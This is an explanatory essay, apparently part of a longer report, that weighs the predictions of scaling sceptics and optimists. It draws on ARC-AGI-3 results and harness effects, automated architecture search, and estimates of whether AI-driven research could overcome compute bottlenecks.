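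Patel and Sutton also disagree about how people learn. Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to start by copying its elders. Sutton accepts this but considers copying a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with other animals. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

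The history of Go supports Sutton's view, but AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games and always learn who had won. An agent that began with random actions in an office would almost never have a success to learn from. This is a good reason to start with human text, at least until someone finds a better way to explore. Sutton doesn't deny that this could work in principle, but he predicts that researchers will become too attached to it, as he thinks they did to human knowledge in chess and speech recognition.

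No system that learned from experience alone has come close to language models in general ability, so Sutton's prediction remains untested. The prediction also exposes a weakness in his original argument, which can explain either outcome. If language models keep improving, people can credit the compute, and if something else overtakes them, Sutton can blame the human knowledge in their training data. Supporters would have to decide whether learning from human text counts as building in human knowledge before the lesson could predict anything.

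## How have predictions about the limits of scale turned out?

A prediction with a date is harder to explain away than the history of AI, which either side can reinterpret. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and François Chollet have all argued that bigger language models won't be enough for general intelligence, and each has proposed an addition or an alternative. Others expected scale to be enough, and some predicted when it would produce general intelligence.

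### Marcus: symbols and explicit world models

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to combine neural networks with symbolic rules, which apply to every input of the right kind. Suppose a network learns to copy binary numbers from only even examples. Given 111, it may return 110, because every example ended in 0. The rule "output = input" would return 111, since it works for any number. Marcus also wants systems to keep an explicit world model, such as a list of objects and their locations, and update it whenever something changes.

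In a 2020 article, he urged the field to work on both, and in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need* he claims that events have confirmed his view. His evidence is that Meta's latest model was good but not great, and that Elon Musk had admitted his company xAI was "not built right first time around". Both companies had spent enormous sums, so these cases show that money and compute don't guarantee a leading model. But they are weak evidence of a limit to scaling, because rivals were doing better with the same general approach. Most of xAI's founders had also left, so its trouble may have had little to do with architecture.

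In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet that is easier to check. He listed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and predicted that AI would manage fewer than three of them in 2029, which is about three years away.

### LeCun: predicting in an abstract space

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that predicting raw data wastes effort on details that nobody can predict. In a video of a tree on a windy day, for example, the movement of each leaf is close to random, but the tree stays where it is. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which learns by reducing this error:

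error = distance between s(y) and P(s(x), a)

Here x is what a camera sees now, a is an action, and y is what the camera sees afterwards. The network s turns an image into a short list of numbers, and P predicts the next list from the current one and the action. Because P predicts these numbers rather than the image itself, the system can ignore the leaves. Giving every image the same numbers would make the error zero, so training has to penalise that. To plan, the system uses P to predict the results of various actions and picks those that should bring it closest to its goal.

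According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move particular objects it had not seen before. LeCun has since started a company, AMI Labs, to develop models like V-JEPA 2. So far, these models can plan only fairly short, specific tasks, and none has come close to a language model's range.

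One of LeCun's predictions failed quickly. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that when you push a table, an object on it obviously moves too, but that no text explains this and even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering such questions correctly. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said that "just" scaling language models would not produce human-level AI. That prediction is harder to refute because developers now do much more than enlarge the models.

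The newsletter supports LeCun with the example of driving, which its author learned in about 50 hours. Language models have been trained on every book on the subject and still can't drive. But Waymo's self-driving system, which isn't a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. So language models aren't the only systems that need vast experience, and nobody has yet shown that JEPA removes that need.

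### Sutskever: back to research

Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and started his own laboratory, thinks language models generalise much worse than people do. He thinks the remedy is a better way of learning, which someone still has to discover, and he does not offer a detailed alternative in public. He describes 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

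In November 2025 he told Patel that a machine that learns as well as a person was perhaps 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045, so that forecast could still prove right. His division into ages of research and scaling is less useful as a prediction, because laboratories did both before 2025 and have done both since. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research as well as "big bets" on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

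### Chollet: program search guided by intuition

Chollet thinks general intelligence needs program synthesis, in which a system writes a small program to fit each new problem. The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 200 basic operations on a grid, there are 3.2 × 10^11 programs of five steps. If a neural network can use the puzzle to narrow each step to five plausible operations, the search only has to check 3,125 programs against the examples.

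In 2024 François Chollet called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Nobody can check the second claim, because we can't see what would have happened if the money had gone elsewhere. Chollet had already built a test for the first, ARC-AGI. The table shows how scores on its three versions have changed.

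| Version | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Contest winner, brute-force program search | 20% | – |
| 1 | 2024 | Contest entry, test-time training | 53.5% | – |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview | 87.5% | about $4,500 per puzzle |
| 1 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | about $12 per puzzle |
| 2 | 2025 | Contest winner, 4 billion parameters | 24% | – |
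| 2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% | about $16 per puzzle |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's context management | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole test |
| 3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | – |

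The contest entries faced a different set of secret puzzles from the commercial models, so small differences in score between the two groups mean little. In test-time training, the system adjusts its parameters using the puzzle's examples before answering.

Part of Chollet's prediction held. *ARC-AGI-3*, the technical paper on the benchmark's third version, reports that language models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, despite years of extra pretraining. The breakthrough came with o3, which reasons at length. But o3 was also built on a language model, so such models still had a lot of room for progress when Chollet called them a dead end about six months before it arrived.

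The foundation that runs the test has been wrong too. Before launching version 3, it expected AI to need many more actions than people to learn a new game, even when the AI eventually won. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Purely symbolic program search has improved as well. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which has no neural network. It searches for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. It solved 13.33% of the public version 2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. GPT-5.2 Pro solved four times that share of the secret puzzles, at several hundred thousand times the cost. Combining AlexNot with the 2025 contest winner, a neural system, gave 31.53% on the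 contest leaderboard. This fits Chollet's view that symbolic search and neural networks complement each other, but most of the combined score probably came from the neural system.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A model playing a version 3 game receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, chooses an action and receives the next grid. The harness, the software around the model, controls how much of the earlier play the model receives.

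OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest material once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is only about 42 grids even at one character per cell. OpenAI's models had learned to work with access to their earlier reasoning. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn in this test.

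OpenAI changed two settings so that one kept the reasoning and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra on secret games with two setups. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the "Provider Adapter" keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

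| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a lot with the standard harness. Oddly, with the standard harness, no reasoning worked better than a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which carry over to the next turn.

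TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points. This favours harness design over inference compute. The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved.

But the headline goes too far, because the harness can't play the games without a good model. Sol scored 38.3% with its memory intact, on public games easier than the secret ones. Astra scored 62.7% on the secret games without that help. At least in this comparison, the improvement from Sol to Astra therefore raised scores more than the memory did. Many news reports also made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two models used different harnesses.

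A harness can contain much more human knowledge than this. Researchers built the Duke harness with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, which the researchers had in effect solved for the model, but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter contains nothing about games, and OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products. The adapter is closer to the general methods that Sutton wants people to build in than to a theory of how minds play games.

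Whether 62.7% or 99.9% is the fairer score depends on what one wants to know. ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should manage with only its own notes, and the standard harness treats every company's model alike. But the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

Neither score shows that Astra learns as cheaply as a person. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game across 55 games, while the human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score also doesn't account for what the model learned before the test, and ARC Prize can't check whether that included similar games.

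### Are these still scaled language models?

Astra still produces text one token at a time, and nobody gave it a module for spatial reasoning or a list of the rules that games tend to follow. Supporters of scaling can argue that everything since GPT-3 has been a new way to use more compute, through reinforcement learning in training and long reasoning on each question.

The sceptics can point to how Astra uses that compute. While playing, it invented a shorthand for its notes. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for moving two mechanisms in a certain order. Other notes recorded the player's position and direction. These notes form an explicit symbolic world model, much like what Marcus recommended, although no person designed it.

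When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it also wrote programs for particular games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat, for patrols and for comparing its predictions with what happened. This looks like Chollet's program synthesis, with a language model supplying the intuition. Smaller models can do some of this too, and ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for version 3 to a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python.

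Techniques first used in the harness can also be built into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which people ask a model to write out its steps. Researchers first did this with GPT-3. OpenAI then developed the idea internally and released o1, which reasons this way without being asked. An engineer who studied only GPT-3's architecture or only its size would have missed this change.

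Both sides can claim to have been right, mainly because the meaning of "scale" has changed. In 2020 it usually meant larger networks and more pretraining data, and the sceptics were right that something was missing from that approach. Amodei now uses the word to include reinforcement learning on many kinds of task. Scale in this broader sense has done far better than the sceptics expected, but it includes many of the things they said were missing. Marcus and LeCun's least accurate predictions were about what models built on text could never do. They were better at naming abilities that a capable system would need, such as a model of its surroundings.

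*ARC-AGI-3* proposes a different limit, that reasoning models can automate work only where the base model knows the subject well and the answers can be checked exactly. People can reason in unfamiliar subjects too. The version 3 games were supposed to be unfamiliar, so Astra's results count against a strict version of this claim. But the games also signal when a level is complete, and their rules never change. School reform, to return to an earlier example, has no such signal and no fixed rules.

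### Predictions by people who expected scale to suffice

The optimists' record is no better. In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual person by the end of 2025. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* tracks how the date moved. By January 2026 it was the end of 2026 or 2027, and later that year Musk said AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or perhaps 2028. The predicted date has stayed one or two years away for three years, which counts against the forecast even if it eventually turns out to be right.

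More careful people also expected too much of 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the case for very fast progress, which rested on huge increases in reinforcement learning and on successful large training runs, fairly convincing. Progress was measured by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Very fast progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Instead, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. This raised annual growth from about 3.9-fold to 6.5-fold, without a sudden leap.

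When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize disagreed, calling Astra's results a major milestone but pointing out that its own games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

Results from the next model support that caution. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that ARC Prize confirmed the model's 100% score on ARC-AGI-3, but doesn't name the harness. However, the model scored 53 on an index of coding ability, the same as GPT-6 Astra. Users complained that it stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions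 and sometimes got stuck repeating steps. These complaints are anecdotal, and OpenAI reports gains on professional work, but a perfect score on unfamiliar games evidently doesn't guarantee reliability at ordinary jobs.

### What do AI researchers expect?

The survey sceptics cite most often is in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, more than 60% also saw an important role for symbolic methods in any system approaching human-like reasoning.

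Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67% of the 475 respondents were from universities and 19% from companies. If they were a random sample of researchers, the 76% figure would be accurate to within about four points. But people chose whether to respond, and probably few of them had worked on the largest models. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. Respondents in early 2025 might have included reasoning models, which were only a few months old, or considered only pretraining. The survey is good evidence that doubt about scaling was a mainstream view then, but it doesn't show how many would give the same answer after Astra.

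Individual forecasters have since moved towards earlier dates. After a METR report in late 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both published new predictions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi puts the probability that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but worries that some people are overreacting. He notes that most of the evidence had been available for months.

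### How long would a new paradigm take?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2026 that he would bet on "another new architecture" that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus contrasts this with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

Altman conceded less than the title suggests. He said that a better architecture probably exists, not that AGI is impossible without one. Another efficiency gain as large as the transformer's would be very valuable even to a company that believed scale alone was enough.

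Suppose, though, that Marcus is right and AGI does require a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that this still wouldn't put AGI far in the future. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In one common form:

chance of lasting at least s more years = t / (t + s)

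The transformer has gone nine years without a successor of equal importance. The chance that it goes another three is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor by then. The same calculation gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, within about five years. People who believe in language models expect AGI at roughly these dates.

The formula also implies a 25% chance that the wait for a successor to the transformer exceeds 27 years. It therefore weakens the case for being confident that AGI is distant, without giving much reason to expect it soon. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula suggests, because the field now has far more researchers and AI is beginning to help them. However, the next great advance might not be the one AGI requires, or AGI might require two.

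He also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and most of that time went into scaling up. Laboratories already have the computers now. If language models stopped improving, laboratories would try the alternatives they had on hand until one worked, and then scale it.

This seems right for a new architecture that learns from the same text and runs on the same chips. It is less convincing for LeCun's or Sutton's proposals, in which a machine learns by acting. A laboratory can't make a robot's practice in a kitchen or a patient's recovery go faster by buying more chips, so it would need good simulations or a method that learns from very little experience.

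## Can compute find better designs by itself?

Altman is betting on an architecture better than the transformer, which either people or a computer might find. A computer can search by proposing designs, training each one and keeping the best. If this worked well enough, a laboratory could get better designs by using more compute, and it would largely no longer have to choose between the two. Researchers have tried this for about a decade, and the results depend heavily on how much design work people had already put into the search.

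### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used one neural network to design others. The designer, a small LSTM, specified an image classifier layer by layer. For each layer, it chose the height, width and number of filters (a convolutional network's pattern detectors), with four options for each. It also chose which earlier layers to connect to. The system then trained each resulting classifier, measured its accuracy on images not used in training, and used the result to train the designer by reinforcement learning.

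With 64 combinations per layer, there are about 10^27 possible networks of 15 layers, even without counting the connections. The system trained 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics chips at once. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories, compared with 3.74% for the best earlier network of a similar kind. Another hand-designed network in the same comparison did better, misclassifying 3.46%.

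People had chosen most of the design in advance, including convolution, normalisation and optional connections that skip layers. When Zoph and Le searched for a network to predict text, they gave every candidate a memory variable modelled on the LSTM's. The search found a design that beat the LSTM, but it could not have found the transformer, which appeared a year later, because every candidate read text one step at a time.

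Searching soon took much less compute. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) reports that the original search used 800 chips for three to four weeks. Its own method used one chip for less than four hours and found a network with a 2.82% error rate. That is roughly 100,000 times less chip time, although the chips differed. But when a search covers only a narrow range of designs, its success may be due more to that range than to the search method. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), reinforcement learning beat random choice by only a little over one percentage point with the same compute.

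A search on small models can also pick the wrong design for large ones, as Tay's results for the Evolved Transformer showed.

### AutoML-Zero

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argued in *AutoML-Zero* that expert-designed building blocks bias a search towards what experts already know. They searched for complete learning algorithms, written as short programs using 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. None of the operations calculated a derivative or came from machine learning. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from the correct answers.

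The search started with empty programs and imitated evolution. At each step it picked about ten programs at random, copied the best of them, usually made a random change to the copy, and discarded the oldest program in the population. Even for a trivial task, good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12. If a thousand processor cores each tested 10,000 programs a second, they would test about 4 × 10^12 programs in five days, so random search might find only a handful that could do the task.

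Evolution did much better. It found two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, then programs that beat such networks at telling two kinds of small image apart. Some of these programs averaged their parameters over training. When data were scarce, the search found something like dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one part.

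This is good evidence that a search can discover learning techniques without being given them. However, people already knew these techniques, and the division into predicting and learning still came from people. The search also tested 10,000 programs a second, which gave each one a ten-thousandth of a second of processor time, far too little to test an idea that helps only in large models.

### Language models as designers

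Language models can replace the random changes with more promising ones, as in AlphaEvolve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites Google DeepMind's report that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. That is worth having on an expensive training run, but it would take about 110 cuts of that size to triple training efficiency, one common estimate of a year's progress.

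*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an independent test run in 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed gained, but the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The comparison is rough because the agents' results come from a single run and the human cost from interviews. Still, it suggests that agents were good at finding the easy improvements and that more compute alone didn't lead them to the hard ones.

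People also have to decide how much structure to put around the model. In *SimpleEvol*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models in several search systems, on three problems of the same kind as finding a short route through many cities. Some systems had separate instructions for combining, altering and criticising programs, while SimpleEvol let the model keep revising one program with few instructions. The systems with less human-designed structure gained more from stronger models, as Sutton would expect.

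But Zhu and colleagues scored each system by dividing 1 by its error, which favours systems that were already better. If a stronger model cuts one system's error from 4% to 2% and another's from 2% to 1%, both errors halve, but the first score rises by 25 and the second by 50. The experiment also didn't involve designing neural networks, so it supports Sutton's view of search systems more than it supports any forecast about new architectures.

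### Can more researchers make up for too little compute?

If a language model could do everything an AI researcher does, a laboratory could run a huge number of copies, but it would still have a limited number of chips for experiments. The value of the extra copies would depend on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

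The table shows research output when compute stays at 1 and labour grows. It gives the two inputs equal weight and uses these formulas:

Elasticity of 2: output = (½√compute + ½√labour)²

Elasticity of 0.5: output = 1 / (½/compute + ½/labour)

| Labour | Output if elasticity is 2 | Output if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 2.00 |

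If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2, adding researchers always helps a lot, perhaps because they choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. If it is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers can't double output, because they don't have enough chips to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how laboratories responded to prices. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, while one with an elasticity of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much. The data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

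They then repeated the estimate, counting experiments at close to full size instead of raw compute. Such experiments need more compute as models grow, so a laboratory whose research compute and largest training run both grow tenfold can run no more of them than before. With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. In that case, they argue, AI researchers could cause runaway progress on a fixed stock of chips only if human researchers could have done so too, which they find implausible.

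The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This implies that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The first estimate is also fragile, because calculating the price of compute differently lowered the estimate to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes.

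A laboratory could answer this better by randomly varying how much labour and compute each team gets, but that would be expensive. Theorists often leave the question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI labour replacing human labour, but states that it doesn't cover whether a shortage of experimental compute could prevent an explosion.

### How much compute did past discoveries need?

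Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Training GPT-3 took several thousand times as much. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

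About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with only eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI laboratories. But Barnett counted only published experiments that led to a success. He left out failed attempts, most of the later tests at larger scale and the earlier work on which each innovation built, so his results are weaker evidence than they seem that clever researchers can manage with little compute.

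Excluding innovations that needed almost no operations, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. That could mean discoveries are getting harder to make with small experiments, or just that researchers use whatever chips they have. Barnett notes that a chip shortage would encourage them to run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

### Improvements that appear only at scale

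Inventing the transformer took little compute, but by Gundlach's extrapolation its advantage over the LSTM grew about a hundredfold between 10^16 FLOP and the compute budgets of 2023. If the advantage of the best designs generally grows with compute, a shortage of compute makes those designs harder to recognise as well as less useful.

Suppose an established design has a reducible loss of C^(−0.1), and a new one has 1.2 × C^(−0.12), where C is compute as a multiple of some small budget. The new design's loss is higher at 1,000 times that budget (0.52 compared with 0.50) but lower at a million times (0.23 compared with 0.25). A researcher who kept only the winner of the smaller test would discard the design that is better at the larger scale.

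A more careful researcher could measure both designs at several small sizes and extrapolate to full size. If experiments a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't remove the bottleneck unless AI researchers become steadily better at such extrapolation. Extrapolation can also fail, as it did with HybridNorm, which looked good at 1.2 billion parameters and crashed at 3 billion. Epoch AI cites a researcher who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Epoch AI adds that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, so someone who tried it then might have given up on the idea.

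Epoch AI also gives several ways around the bottleneck. There may be many undiscovered improvements that work at any scale, or designs whose advantage grows so fast that today's compute is enough. Improvements to data may depend less on scale, in which case automated researchers could make progress by building better training problems for reinforcement learning. The essay suggests that such new designs are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them, but concedes that a large number of brilliant automated researchers might find them.

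*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason why people might have missed better designs. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they had little incentive to look for designs that make the most of a fixed amount. Researchers who expected no new chips would look for different designs. This is a plausible reason to search, but nobody has yet shown what such a search would find.

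### What the laboratories report

Laboratories have published some measurements of how much AI helps their own research, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects. All of them are self-reported:

- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive.
- The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
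- Anthropic compared choices made by Claude and by human researchers during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025.
- OpenAI said that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

The last figure measures use rather than discovery. A share that grew 100-fold must also have started at 1% or less. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and people misjudge their own productivity, so the fourfold estimate is probably too high. The comparison of research choices comes closest to measuring design ability, but choosing well between options is only part of finding a new architecture.

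The same paper uses the fourfold estimate to examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. It assumes that tripling research effort triples the efficiency of algorithms, as it roughly has in the past. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%. Claude gained 16 points between early 2025 and Opus 4.8. Even if that made research four times as productive, the increase was only 9% per point. At that rate, seven points would raise effort about 1.8-fold, not the threefold required.

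The gain per point seems to be rising, and the 15% threshold is very uncertain. If algorithms and data improve training tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, rather than threefold, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7%, and progress would already be sustaining itself. But Forethought considers the possibility that algorithms would improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would double the threshold, back to about 15%.
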